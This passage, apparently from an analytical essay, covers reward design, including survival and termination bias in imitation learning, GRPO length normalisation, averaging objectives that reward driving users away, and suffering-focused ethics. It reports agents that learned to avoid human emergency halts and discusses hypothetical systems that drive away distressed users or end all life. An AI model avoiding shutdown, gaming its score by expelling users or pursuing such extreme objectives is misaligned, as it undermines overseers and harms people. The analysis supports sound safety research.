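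To remedy this, they changed the task so that the episode didn't end at the goal. An agent that reached it went straight back to the start and kept collecting reward. With this change, agents did well at every discount factor below 1. The change helped less for agents that mainly updated their estimates for nearby squares. They still had trouble with generous trainers, because they could settle into a rewarding loop before learning what lay beyond it.

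### Imitation learning and the hidden zero

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known account of the problem in imitation learning in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. They acknowledge that researchers had described agents looping for reward as early as 1999, but they showed that popular imitation methods cause the problem by implicitly assigning a value of zero to the end of each episode.

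In these methods, an agent learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. A separate network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that each move came from the expert, and the agent's reward increases with D. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and another, log D, is never positive. Since the ending counts as 0, the first formula gives the agent an incentive to keep going, while the second gives it an incentive to stop.

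Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle to the goal. A second agent goes from the start to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again, and then to the goal.

The best possible discriminator divides the expert's share of each move by the sum of the expert's share and the agent's share. Moving from start to middle makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the agent's, so D is 0.5. Moving from middle to goal makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3. The expert never goes back, so for that move D is 0. With the positive formula and base-10 logarithms, the three rewards are about 0.301, 0.477 and 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are

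expert: 0.301 + 0.99 × 0.477 ≈ 0.77

looping agent: 0.301 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.301 + 0.97 × 0.477 ≈ 1.06

The looping agent scores higher than the expert it is meant to copy. Going back earns nothing, but it lets the agent collect 0.301 a second time, and reaching the goal two steps later reduces the value of its reward only a little. Natural logarithms would multiply both returns by about 2.3 and leave the order unchanged. With these rewards, the expert's route scores higher only if the discount factor is below about 0.73, which is much lower than most designers would choose.

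Kostrikov and colleagues showed that much of an agent's apparent skill can come from the sign of the reward. In an experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they replaced the discriminator with one that always output 0.5, so every move earned the same positive reward and the demonstrations had no effect. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than a standard method that copies the demonstrations directly. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls into a bad position, so a constant positive reward was enough to teach it to stay up. A researcher who saw only the score could easily have concluded that the agent had learned from the expert.

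The same positive formula failed on a task that should end quickly. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks in as few steps as possible, and people provided demonstrations using a virtual-reality headset. The agent did not learn to imitate them, even with 600 demonstrations.

They proposed learning a reward for the ending as well. They added a marker to each state showing whether the episode was over, and had the discriminator score the ending state like any other. If experts typically finish, finishing earns a high reward. The ending state lasts forever, so a reward of x there is worth γx/(1 − γ), which is 99x at a discount factor of 0.99. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to copy its human demonstrators.

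### Survival bias and termination bias

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) named the two failures in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. Survival bias is the tendency of an agent with positive rewards to prolong an episode instead of completing the task. Termination bias is the tendency of an agent with negative rewards to end the episode as quickly as it can.

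They worked out when survival bias should appear if the discriminator is perfect. Suppose it gives a reward of R for each expert move and 0 for any other. An agent copies the expert until one move before the goal, then alternates between a wrong move and a right one without ever finishing. Up to that point it has earned the same as the expert. From there, measured in units of R at that moment, the expert earns 1 by finishing, while the looping agent earns

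γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²)

Looping is at least as good as finishing when the discount factor γ satisfies γ ≥ 1 − γ², which means γ is about 0.618 or more. At 0.5, looping is worth 0.67 and finishing is better. At 0.9, looping is worth about 4.7, and at 0.99 about 50. This assumes that the loop can continue forever, so a time limit would reduce the value of looping.

Jena and colleagues instead recommend the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative and which they call neutral. A perfect discriminator would give R for an expert move and −R for any other. In units of R, the looping agent's sum from the last move onwards becomes −1 + γ − γ² + …, which is negative at every discount factor, so finishing is better. Ending the episode early with a wrong move is also worse than finishing, because it replaces a reward with a penalty.

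They compared the formulas on five small grid tasks. In Empty the agent walks to a goal square, and in DoorKey it must first find a key and unlock a door. Both episodes end only at the goal or at the time limit. The other three tasks can also end early in failure. GoToDoor has four doors, and opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, but the episode ends when the blue door opens, even if the red one is still closed. In DistShift the agent must cross a room to a goal without touching lava, and touching either ends the episode. The table shows how often agents succeeded, over 20 trials for each of three training runs.

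| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Negative, discriminator always at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward for the ending | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Agents with positive rewards almost never succeeded, and their episodes always ran until the time limit. Agents with negative rewards did well when reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode early. In Empty, they succeeded every time even when the discriminator was useless, because a constant penalty per step is enough to teach that task. In GoToDoor, the same penalty led agents to open the nearest door, which was sometimes the red one.

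The 2018 solution did badly on tasks that could end in more than one way. It uses a single ending state, so an agent that opens the wrong door reaches the same state as an expert who opens the right one, and collects the same long stream of reward. Its 26% success rate in GoToDoor is about what an agent would get by opening a door at random. Jena and colleagues used their own version of the method, with a different learning algorithm, so the exact figures may not apply to the original. The explanation still applies because it depends only on the shared ending state.

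The evidence for neutral rewards is weaker than the evidence against positive ones. In GoToDoor, neutral rewards beat negative rewards by about two trials out of 60. Kostrikov and colleagues objected to the same formula two years earlier. Early in training, an agent behaves nothing like the expert, so the discriminator easily tells the two apart and nearly all the agent's rewards are negative. The agent may then learn to end episodes quickly before it has learned anything else. They saw this as a problem for tasks where the agent has to survive, such as walking. None of the five grid tasks is of this kind.

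### A pair of tests

A good score on a single task cannot show whether an imitation method has learned from the expert or merely has a helpful bias. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tests to separate these explanations. In both, the agent can move between two states for ten steps, or end the episode early by moving to a third. In EarlyTerm+ every reward is 1, so the best policy is to stay. In EarlyTerm− every reward is −1, so the best policy is to leave as soon as possible. A method biased towards long episodes will pass the first test and fail the second, and a method biased towards short episodes will do the reverse.

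Of three publicly available implementations of the same imitation algorithm, two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third did the opposite. All three had demonstrations from an expert who behaved perfectly, so whether an agent stayed or left depended on the implementation.

Freire and colleagues also tested a method that learns from comparisons between pairs of short clips, and its results ranged from random to perfect. The clips were all the same length, so every clip in these tests had the same total reward, and comparing them could not show whether a step was worth 1 or −1. The agent kept the random reward function it had started with.

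### Bonuses and stopping rules in 2026

Robotics researchers now use survival bonuses openly. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains robots to walk using recordings of human movement, adds a constant positive reward at each step to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive. This is sensible for a walking robot, because an early ending usually means it has fallen over.

*SafeExplorer* (2026) lists conventions for three simulated robots that differ in ways a reader of the results might not notice. HalfCheetah gets a penalty of 1 on the final step. Ant, which has four legs, gets a bonus of 1 at every step, including the step on which it fails. Go1, another four-legged robot, loses its bonus when it falls, but its reward for a step can never drop below zero. Later steps therefore can't lower Go1's return, so ending an episode early can never raise it.

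A constant bonus can be strong enough to supply most of the pressure to survive. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a simulated body driven by muscles, whose reward at each step was 1 minus a charge for effort. The body's estimated chance of survival was 69.1% when trained on this reward and 68.3% when trained for survival alone, without the effort charge, a difference within the margin of error. The constant 1 already supplied about as much pressure to survive as the training could use. The paper tested only one body, and a larger effort charge could change the result.

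The same pressure causes problems when an episode ends in an emergency stop. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes agents that learn while a human expert watches and halts them if something goes wrong. If the learning algorithm treats a halt as the end of the episode, the agent loses all the reward it could have collected afterwards. Even after the researchers removed every explicit penalty for being halted, the agent learned to avoid halts at the expense of everything else, and its success rate at the task collapsed.

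The solution was to treat a halt as an interruption. The episode still stops, but the algorithm credits the agent with the estimated value of the state it would have reached next, instead of counting its future as worth zero. Engineers often handle time limits the same way. The experiment is a warning to anyone who wants AI systems to accept being switched off, because leaving a shutdown penalty out of the reward function does not make an agent indifferent to shutdown.

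Agents that decide when to stop can have the opposite fault. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an image generator to inspect its own pictures, repair them and declare when it was done. The version that worked best gave a penalty of 0.5 for stopping on a wrong picture and no bonus for stopping on a correct one. The researchers then tried adding a bonus for stopping on a correct picture and a penalty of 0.5 for editing a picture that was already correct.

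This reduced the confidence at which stopping broke even from 100% to 50%, and the model began to give up on pictures it could still have repaired. Final accuracy fell from 82 to 79. Of its 116 failures, 112 were wrong pictures it had declared done. The comparison used one training run for each rule, so the three-point fall could partly be noise, but the pattern of failures is what we would expect from the change in incentives. The designers changed the reward for ending an episode rather than adding a constant reward per step, but both shift the balance between stopping and continuing in the same way.

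A step penalty can also distort how an agent behaves when it reaches its goal. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives a reward of −1 at each step until it reaches a target, which ends the episode. A simulated humanoid trained this way lunges at the target and falls over on arrival. Falling doesn't reduce its total reward, because the episode has already ended. The researchers changed the objective so that the humanoid had to stay at the target for several consecutive steps.

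### Time steps and lives

This problem closely resembles population ethics in form, because in both cases the number of terms can change and each term includes the same constant. At −1 per step, the agent takes the harmful exit because one bad outcome lowers the total less than a long series of small penalties, as in the sadistic conclusion. At 1 per step, the agent wanders for 100 steps because many small gains add up to more than one large one, as in the repugnant conclusion.

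The moral objections do not carry over, because a time step is not a person and an agent that takes the wrong exit in a simulated maze causes only a failed training run.

Quitting does not mean that an agent is suffering, either. When Martin and colleagues call their agent "suicidal", they are describing which action has the highest return. If a task always lasts 100 steps and every reward is −1 or 0, adding 2 to each reward would make them all positive without changing how any two courses of action rank. If negative rewards were a sign of misery, this edit would turn a miserable agent into a happy one that could behave exactly as before. Some AI systems may have welfare, but the sign of their rewards is poor evidence about it.

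Designers also have more freedom than moral philosophers. They can attach a different reward to each ending, try several constants and keep the one that leads the agent to complete the task. Philosophers can't choose a critical level for human lives this way, because no experiment can show that 2 is a better level than 5.

Suppose a support chatbot loses 1 point for each message and receives no further score once the user logs off. Its objective has the same structure as the maze with a harmful exit, and driving the user away may be the quickest way to stop the penalties. The user may still be in distress after logging off, but that no longer affects the chatbot's return.

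## Averages when the number being averaged can change

An objective that averages people's scores can favour driving people away, even without a constant at every step. When someone with a below-average score drops out, the average rises even if nobody is better off.

### The average as a moving critical level

Suppose N people have an average welfare of Q, and one more person joins them at welfare w. The average changes by

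(NQ + w) / (N + 1) − Q = (w − Q) / (N + 1)

This is positive if w is above Q and negative if w is below it, so the average view has a critical level equal to the current average. Unlike a fixed critical level, it can change when somebody joins or leaves. If ten people are at 10, adding someone at 9.95 lowers the average. But if a person at 9 joins first, the average drops to about 9.91, and adding the person at 9.95 then raises it.

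The hidden critical level explains why the average view implies the sadistic conclusion. In Sakamoto's example, ten people are at 10, so the critical level is also 10. Each of the 100 extra people at 1 falls 9 short of it, for a total shortfall of 900. Divided among 110 people, this lowers the average by 8.18, to 1.82. The one extra person at −1 falls 11 short, which, divided among 11 people, lowers the average by 1, to 9. The calculation compares each extra life with 10 rather than with zero, so it makes no difference that the lives at 1 are worth living and the life at −1 is not. Even adding two people at 1 lowers the average to 8.5, which is more than adding the person at −1 lowers it.

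In a small population, the average view still differs from a theory with a fixed critical level of 10. If ten people have an average welfare of 10, adding one person at −100 lowers the average to 0, while adding any number of people at 1 leaves it above 1. The average view therefore prefers any number of extra people at 1 to one person at −100. With a fixed critical level of 10, as few as 13 extra people at 1 would be worse than the one person at −100, because they would contribute −117 to the total rather than −110. Tarsney and Thomas showed that this difference fades when the choice leaves most of the population unaffected.

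Removing a person at welfare w from a group of N people with average welfare Q changes the average by (Q − w)/(N − 1), so the average rises whenever that person was below it. Suppose nine people are at 10 and one is at 6, for an average of 9.6. Removing the person at 6 brings the average to 10, and so does increasing their welfare to 10. In general, removing someone has the same effect on the average as raising them to the average of everyone else, and it may be far easier.

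The average view in population ethics normally covers the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives, so killing someone doesn't remove them from the average. It lowers the average if the rest of their life would have been good. But if an objective averages only over the people alive today, or over the current residents of a city, the death or eviction of the person at 6 counts as an improvement.

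### When dissatisfied users leave

Companies often measure the average satisfaction of their current users. Suppose 800 of a service's 1,000 users rate it 8 out of 10 and the other 200 rate it 3.

| What happens | Users | Total of ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1,000 | 7,000 | 7.0 |
| The company improves the service for the 200, who now rate it 6 | 1,000 | 7,600 | 7.6 |
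| The 200 leave | 800 | 6,400 | 8.0 |
| The 200 leave and the others' ratings slip to 7.5 | 800 | 6,000 | 7.5 |

The average is highest if the 200 leave, although nobody gets better service than before. In the last row, the remaining users get worse service and the 200 get none, yet the average is half a point higher than at the start.

Adding up the ratings would rank the options more sensibly here, but only because of where the scale puts zero. If the company treated a rating of 5 as zero, each of the 200 would contribute −2, and their departure would raise the total from 2,000 to 2,400. A safer method is to fix the list of people in advance and keep scoring all 1,000, including those who leave. The company must then decide how to score former users, and could ask some of them how they are doing without the service. Their departure would raise this average only if they were better off without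 it.

Nobody at the company has to want the 200 gone. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, showed how ordinary training can drive out a minority. Developers usually train a model to minimise its average loss, which is a measure of error. In the researchers' account, users who get poor results are more likely to leave, and the company retrains the model on data from whoever is left. For each group of users,

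users next round = users this round × share who stay + new arrivals

In one of their examples, a service has to pick a single number. Half the users want −1 and half want 1, and each user's loss is the squared distance from the number they want. Picking 0 minimises the average loss and gives everyone a loss of 1.

Suppose chance raises the second group's share to 51%. The number that minimizes average loss moves to 0.02, so the larger group's loss falls to 0.96 and the smaller group's rises to 1.04. Under the retention rule Hashimoto and colleagues assume for this example, the larger group's share rises to about 51.1% in the next round. The gap keeps widening until the service caters to only one group.

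They also simulated a more realistic task, in which a model sorts points into two classes by drawing a straight line. Each of two groups started with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 new users every round. One line worked well for both groups, but the best line for one group was no better than chance for the other. Users left in proportion to the model's error rate for their group.

At first the model was about equally accurate for both groups. Random variation then made one group slightly smaller, and retraining shifted the line in favour of the larger group. After 500 rounds, the data contained almost no users from the smaller group.

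"Almost no users" has to refer to the group's share, since new users kept arriving. If the model is wrong 50% of the time for one group and 1% of the time for the other, the groups level off at 2,000 and 100,000 users respectively. The average accuracy over all users would then be about 98%, which hides the smaller group's 50% error rate.

### Protecting a group nobody has identified

Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy, distributionally robust optimisation, is a form of worst-off rule. The developer chooses the minimum share of users, such as 20%, that a group must make up to be protected. Training then minimises the highest average loss that giving some users more weight than others could produce, within a limit set by that share. In practice, the method ignores every loss below a cut-off and squares the amount by which other losses exceed it. Developers don't need to know each user's group,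 which is useful for a speech recogniser whose users never state their accent.

In most runs of the simulation, models trained on average loss quickly lost accuracy for the minority after about 300 rounds. Robust training kept accuracy at about 80%. Even when the minority was 1% of users, the robust model was right for 75% of them.

The researchers also tested autocomplete systems trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in five proportions. Participants recruited online retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects, rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers then put the 1,000 sets of answers into their retention formula. Robust training raised median satisfaction among users of the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, with a slight decline for the majority.

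This is weaker evidence than a trial of a real service. Nobody actually left, and the researchers assigned participants a dialect whether or not they spoke it. Hashimoto and colleagues also warn that an attacker who submits bad data can look like a poorly served minority, and advise against using the method for decisions about loans, crime or admissions.

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) proved in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* that this kind of decline can sustain itself. They use the same formula for arrivals and departures, and consider a service that starts nearly empty. If a group's retention always falls when its share falls, then once its share starts to shrink, it shrinks in every later round. A system that minimises average loss meets this condition if its users leave because of that same loss.

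Common fairness rules may not stop the decline. Zhang and colleagues found that a rule has to equalise, across groups, whatever makes people stay or leave. If a lender approves the same share of applicants from two groups, and applicants leave only because they are rejected, the two groups will stay at the same rate. That rule would not help a speech recogniser's users, who leave because it misunderstands them. A company therefore needs to know why people leave to choose a rule that will keep them.

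In both papers, the system adapts to whoever is left and does not plan ahead. A reinforcement learning agent trained to raise the average rating over many months could do more harm. In the example with 1,000 users, it could learn that driving away the 200 dissatisfied ones raises its score more than helping them would.

### How GRPO scores a group of answers

A similar problem arises in training language models, where the average is often taken over tokens. The two problems share only the mathematics of dividing by a number that can change, since tokens have no welfare and reducing a token's weight does not wrong it.

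Many developers train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, or with one of its successors. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains how GRPO scores answers. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each gets a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Every token in the answer receives the same advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

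The training program also has to combine all these tokens into one update. GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, so it divides each answer's contribution by its length. Two successors from March 2025 change this step. *DAPO*, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, divides by the total number of tokens in all the answers. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, divides by a constant, such as the maximum length of an answer.

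Suppose a model writes four answers, two of them correct. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The table shows how strongly each rule pushes each token up or down, with all values multiplied by 1,000. The rules that divide by answer length or by a constant (here 1,000 tokens) also divide by the number of answers.

| Answer | Tokens | Divided by answer length | Divided by total tokens | Divided by a constant |
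|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | +2.5 | +1 | +0.25 |
| Correct | 200 | +1.25 | +1 | +0.25 |
| Wrong | 200 | −1.25 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Wrong | 500 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |

When the rule divides by answer length, each token in the long wrong answer gets 40% of the penalty given to a token in the shorter one. Each token in the shorter correct answer gets twice the reward of a token in the longer one. Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO favours short answers when the model is right and long ones when it is wrong.

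### Which division is neutral

Researchers disagree about which rule is neutral, partly because they mean different things by bias. One natural test is whether a rule still pursues the stated aim of the training, which is to maximise the expected reward of an answer. A standard result says that the best direction in which to adjust the model is the average, over the answers it might write, of

(reward − b) × sum over tokens of the gradient of log-probability

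The gradient shows how to adjust the model to make a token more likely. The formula sums over tokens because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The baseline b, for which GRPO uses the group's average reward, reduces noise. It doesn't change the average direction, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1.

This formula does not divide by the length of the answer. Dividing by a constant is harmless because it scales every update by the same factor. Liu and colleagues give the full derivation and conclude that the objective should include neither answer length nor the standard deviation.

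Dividing by answer length L changes what the training maximises. The standard result holds for any score, not only the reward, so using (reward − b)/L in the update amounts to maximising the expected value of (reward − b)/L, with b held at its current value. If b is 0.5, a wrong answer scores −0.0025 at 200 tokens and −0.001 at 500 tokens, and making it longer always brings its score closer to zero.

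Dividing by the length L also makes the baseline affect which answers the training favours, as a constant per step does when an agent can change the length of an episode. The baseline contributes −b/L, which is a smaller penalty for longer answers.

Dividing by total tokens is nearly neutral. All the tokens in a group get equal weight, so a long wrong answer compares with a short one as it would if the rule divided by a constant. A small distortion remains because each answer's length is part of the total. Suppose a group has 16 answers of 500 tokens each. If one wrong answer doubles in length, the penalty on each of its tokens falls by about 6%, compared with 50% when the rule divides by answer length. The distortion shrinks if the program divides by the total for many groups at once.

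Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, find that dividing by answer length and dividing by total tokens both introduce bias. They agree that dividing by answer length gives too little weight to long answers. Dividing by total tokens, they argue, gives wrong answers more total weight than correct ones if the wrong answers are longer on average. In the table, the wrong answers contain 700 of the 1,000 tokens and so have 70% of the weight. *ARLArena* (2026), which compares training methods for AI agents, similarly warns that averaging over all tokens may favour long runs.

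The formula for expected reward adds up a term for every token, so a longer answer is supposed to contribute more terms. Unequal total weight is therefore not a bias in Liu and colleagues' sense. Huang and colleagues have a different aim, which is to balance the influence of correct and wrong answers. This may make training more stable.

Their own rule averages separately over all the tokens in correct answers and all the tokens in wrong ones, then weights each average by the number of answers of that kind. In the example, every token in a correct answer gets +1.67 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.71, so long wrong answers no longer get a lighter penalty per token than short ones in the same group. But if all the wrong answers doubled in length, the penalty per token would halve. If a group has only one wrong answer, the rule treats that answer exactly as GRPO does.

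Huang and colleagues also describe Dr. GRPO as averaging over all tokens, but the method as originally published divides by a constant. Both versions give tokens the same relative weights within a group, but across groups, dividing by each group's total tokens gives less weight per token to questions with long answers.

He, Luo and colleagues (*VL Norm*, 2025) agree that Dr. GRPO is unbiased, but point out that it is noisier than GRPO. They had a model write 128 answers to one maths question and found that the noise in each answer's estimate of the best direction for updating the model grew roughly in proportion to the answer's length. They therefore weight each answer by the inverse of its length, then rescale the weights so that they add up to the same constant in every group.

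The paper describes this method as unbiased too, but its proof treats the lengths of the answers as fixed, when the model's choices actually determine them. In the version with the least noise, the relative weights within a group are exactly those of GRPO, so the 500-token wrong answer still gets 40% of the penalty per token that the 200-token one gets. A setting moves the method gradually towards Dr. GRPO, but this adds noise.

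Dividing by a constant is therefore neutral with respect to expected reward, and dividing by total tokens is nearly so. This does not establish which rule trains the best model, because a less noisy rule can speed up learning even if it optimizes a slightly different objective. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, He and colleagues found that adding their method to DAPO cut the training needed to reach the same accuracy from 1,000 steps to 375.

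### What happened to the wrong answers

Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition maths questions with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer as rewards rose with both methods. With GRPO they kept growing after rewards began rising more slowly, while Dr. GRPO kept their length in check. On five maths benchmarks, wrong answers were much shorter after training with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO, and the model reasoned about as well.

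The answers of DeepSeek's R1-Zero model grew steadily longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argue that the lengthening may be partly a product of GRPO's denominator. Their experiment does not rule out a real benefit from longer reasoning, since answers also grew longer with Dr. GRPO.

Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. For example, if one answer in 16 is correct, the standard deviation is about 0.24, compared with 0.5 when half are correct, so the harder question gets about twice the weight. Removing that extra weight could also affect answer lengths, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of removing the length division.

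*RL in Name Only* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about long wrong answers and tests it on Countdown. With GRPO, wrong answers at first became shorter and then much longer, while correct ones lengthened only slightly. When the researchers trained a model only on its correct answers, its correct and wrong answers stayed similar in length. This suggests that penalising wrong answers contributes to the lengthening, as the algebra predicts. But leaving out all the wrong answers changes much more than the denominator, so this evidence is less direct than the comparison with Dr. GRPO.

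*DAPO* gives practical reasons for changing the rule. Very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition, which GRPO penalised too weakly, and the change was also meant to help models learn more from good long answers. Dividing by total tokens raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 41 to 42, a small part of the rise from 30 to 50 that all the changes produced together. The paper describes more stable training and healthier growth in answer length as the more important benefits.

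*Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) also reports faster and more stable training when every token has equal weight. It describes this rule as a deviation from its standard objective, which gives every answer equal weight.

Huang and colleagues got more mixed results when they compared their balanced rule with the two common ones, using two models and two sets of training questions. The balanced rule had the highest final accuracy in three of the four combinations and the highest peak accuracy in two. One of these leads was about two percentage points, and the others were below half a point. Dividing by total tokens generally worked better for the model whose answers varied more in length, while dividing by answer length worked better at the end of training for the model with a larger length gap between correct and wrong answers.

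Developers may also divide by length without deciding to. Liu and colleagues examined five popular open-source programs for PPO, an older training method, and found that all five divided by answer length even though PPO's formula does not. They suspect the practice comes from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Developers pack this text into blocks of equal length, so averaging over a block means dividing by a constant. In reinforcement learning, answers vary in length, so dividing by length gives long wrong answers a smaller penalty per token.

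## Suffering thresholds that no benefit can outweigh

Most of the objectives discussed so far let enough small gains make up for any loss, even the torture of one person. Some philosophers deny that benefits to others could ever compensate for torture, and they treat suffering differently from other losses when ranking outcomes. They disagree about how to do this, and an AI system following one of their theories could act very differently from one following another.

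### Four ways to rank suffering

Let H be the total happiness in an outcome and S the total suffering. Let E be the part of S that lies beyond a suffering threshold, such as the suffering of someone being tortured.

- Negative utilitarianism counts only suffering, so value = −S.
- A view with finite extra weight sets value = H − kS, where k is a number above 1.
- Lexical priority for all suffering ranks outcomes by −S and uses H only to break ties.
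- Lexical priority beyond a threshold ranks outcomes by −E and uses H − S only to break ties.

The word "lexical" refers to the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

| Future | H | S | E | Total view (H − S) | Suffering weighted by 5 (H − 5S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty world | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quiet paradise | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
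| Ordinary world | 400 | 20 | 0 | 380 | 300 |
| World with torture | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 800 | 0 |

The world with torture is best on the total view. Negative utilitarianism ranks the empty world and the quiet paradise joint first, because neither contains any suffering. Lexical priority for all suffering breaks that tie in favour of the paradise. The threshold view and the view that weights suffering by 5 both rank the ordinary world first. If happiness in the world with torture rose above 1,300, the weighted view would rank that world first, but the threshold view would still rank it last, however happy it became.

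### The case for each view

One argument for negative utilitarianism is that there is no positive welfare to set against suffering. Knutsson (2019) defends this claim in *The world destruction argument*, and reports never having had an experience that felt better than neutral. On this account, people who call a spa visit pleasant are comparing it with their usual discomfort, and the main feeling after a great success is relief. In an essay on population ethics, Knutsson (2024) quotes the philosopher Christoph Fehige's comparison of a life to a barrel of water. Removing one glass makes a full barrel less full, but nothing could make a full barrel fuller. Similarly, one frustrated desire makes a life slightly worse than it could be, and a life with no frustration is only neutral.

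Many people would say they have had plainly good experiences. Knutsson replies that the two sides may be classifying the same experiences differently, and doubts there is much more to say. The argument therefore has little force for anyone whose own experience seems to contradict it.

Giving suffering finite extra weight keeps happiness in the sum and avoids most of the problems with risk discussed below. *Lexical priority to extreme suffering* (Vinding, 2022) points out that it can also produce many of the same results as a lexical rule. If badness rises faster than intensity, a single case of the worst suffering could be worse than all the mild suffering that could ever physically exist. A designer who wanted this result would need a weight that grows with intensity, because a constant k gives a unit of torture the same weight as a unit of headache.

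In 1997, Clark Wolf proposed a theory that gives lexical priority to reducing misery. It ranks outcomes first by how little misery they contain, and lets other principles break ties. It rules out, in words that Knutsson quotes, "the purchase of bliss for some at the price of misery for others". A gain to one person does not relieve another's misery. Unlike negative utilitarianism, the theory can still favour extra happiness that adds no misery.

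If all suffering takes priority over happiness, however, preventing one mild headache matters more than any amount of joy. Limiting the priority to suffering above a threshold avoids this. According to Knutsson's *Value lexicality* (2016), Jamie Mayerfeld holds that no number of people in lifelong bliss could counterbalance the lifelong torture of one person. This view can allow people to accept a headache for the sake of a party, but not torture for the sake of any such pleasure. One version sets the threshold at the point where the sufferer would not agree, at that moment, to continue suffering for any later reward. This leaves the decision to the person best placed to judge, but animals and infants cannot answer the question.

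### The world-destruction argument

The best-known objection to negative utilitarianism is that it seems to recommend killing everyone. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this problem in 1955 for his own theory, which held that no good can outweigh certain evils. R. N. Smart raised it in English in 1958, describing a ruler who could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly. Since the dead do not suffer, a ruler who cared only about minimising suffering would have a duty to do so.

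Painlessly killing everyone in the ordinary world would replace it with the empty world and reduce S from 20 to 0. Negative utilitarianism and lexical priority for all suffering both count that as an improvement. The threshold view does not, because E is already 0 and H − S would fall from 380 to 0. In the world with torture, however, killing everyone would reduce E from 200 to 0, so the threshold view also favours it. Since the real world contains torture, a threshold alone does little to block the argument.

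Knutsson's main reply is that a similar argument applies to the total view. Suppose eight billion people have a total welfare of 400 billion, and somebody could painlessly kill them and replace them with new beings whose total welfare is 401 billion. On the total view, this would be right. Dale Jamieson described a version of this replacement argument in 1984, but philosophers have rarely mentioned it since. Negative utilitarianism would forbid the replacement if the new beings suffered more in total than the people they replaced.

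The total view can also favour killing everyone without replacing them, if future suffering would exceed future happiness. That balance is hard to measure. Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. One gave chickens raised for meat a 3 and the other a −8.

Knutsson also argues that killing to prevent harm is less objectionable than killing to create happiness, and gives the examples of putting down an injured animal and shooting someone who is about to commit murder. These examples support the argument less than they seem to, because killing the animal spares it pain and the attacker is a threat to others, but most of the people the ruler would kill want to live and threaten nobody.

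A more practical reply is that trying to kill everyone would probably increase suffering. If only humans died, more wild animals might live and suffer in their place, and nobody would be left to help them. Sentient life could also evolve again. Knutsson considers AI one of the more feasible causes of human extinction, but an AI that killed everyone might then spread through space and create vast numbers of beings that suffer. However, extinction could also stop humans from spreading suffering beyond Earth. Knutsson concludes that it is not obvious whether killing everyone is more likely to become the best option under negative or total utilitarianism.

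These replies mainly show that the total view is no safer, which doesn't help a designer who must choose an objective for a powerful system. The practical reply is also weakest for such a system, since it relies on the agent being likely to fail or make things worse. Häyry (2023) revises the theory itself in *Exit Duty Generator*, replacing suffering with the frustration of needs to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. Another option is to combine any of these rankings with a separate rule against killing.

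### Suffering just below the line

A threshold also has to be set at a particular intensity of suffering. Suppose suffering comes in 100 grades, from 1 for mild discomfort to 100 for torture, and the threshold falls between grades 70 and 71. An hour at grade 71 for one person then counts as worse than an hour at grade 70 for each of a trillion people, even if nobody could tell the two grades apart.

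The sequence argument turns this into a general objection. Most people would agree that ten people suffering at grade 99 is worse than one person suffering at grade 100, and that a hundred people at grade 98 is worse still. After 99 such steps, 10⁹⁹ people are in mild discomfort, which is supposedly worse than one person being tortured. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must reject one of the steps or deny that "worse than" carries over from one step to the next.

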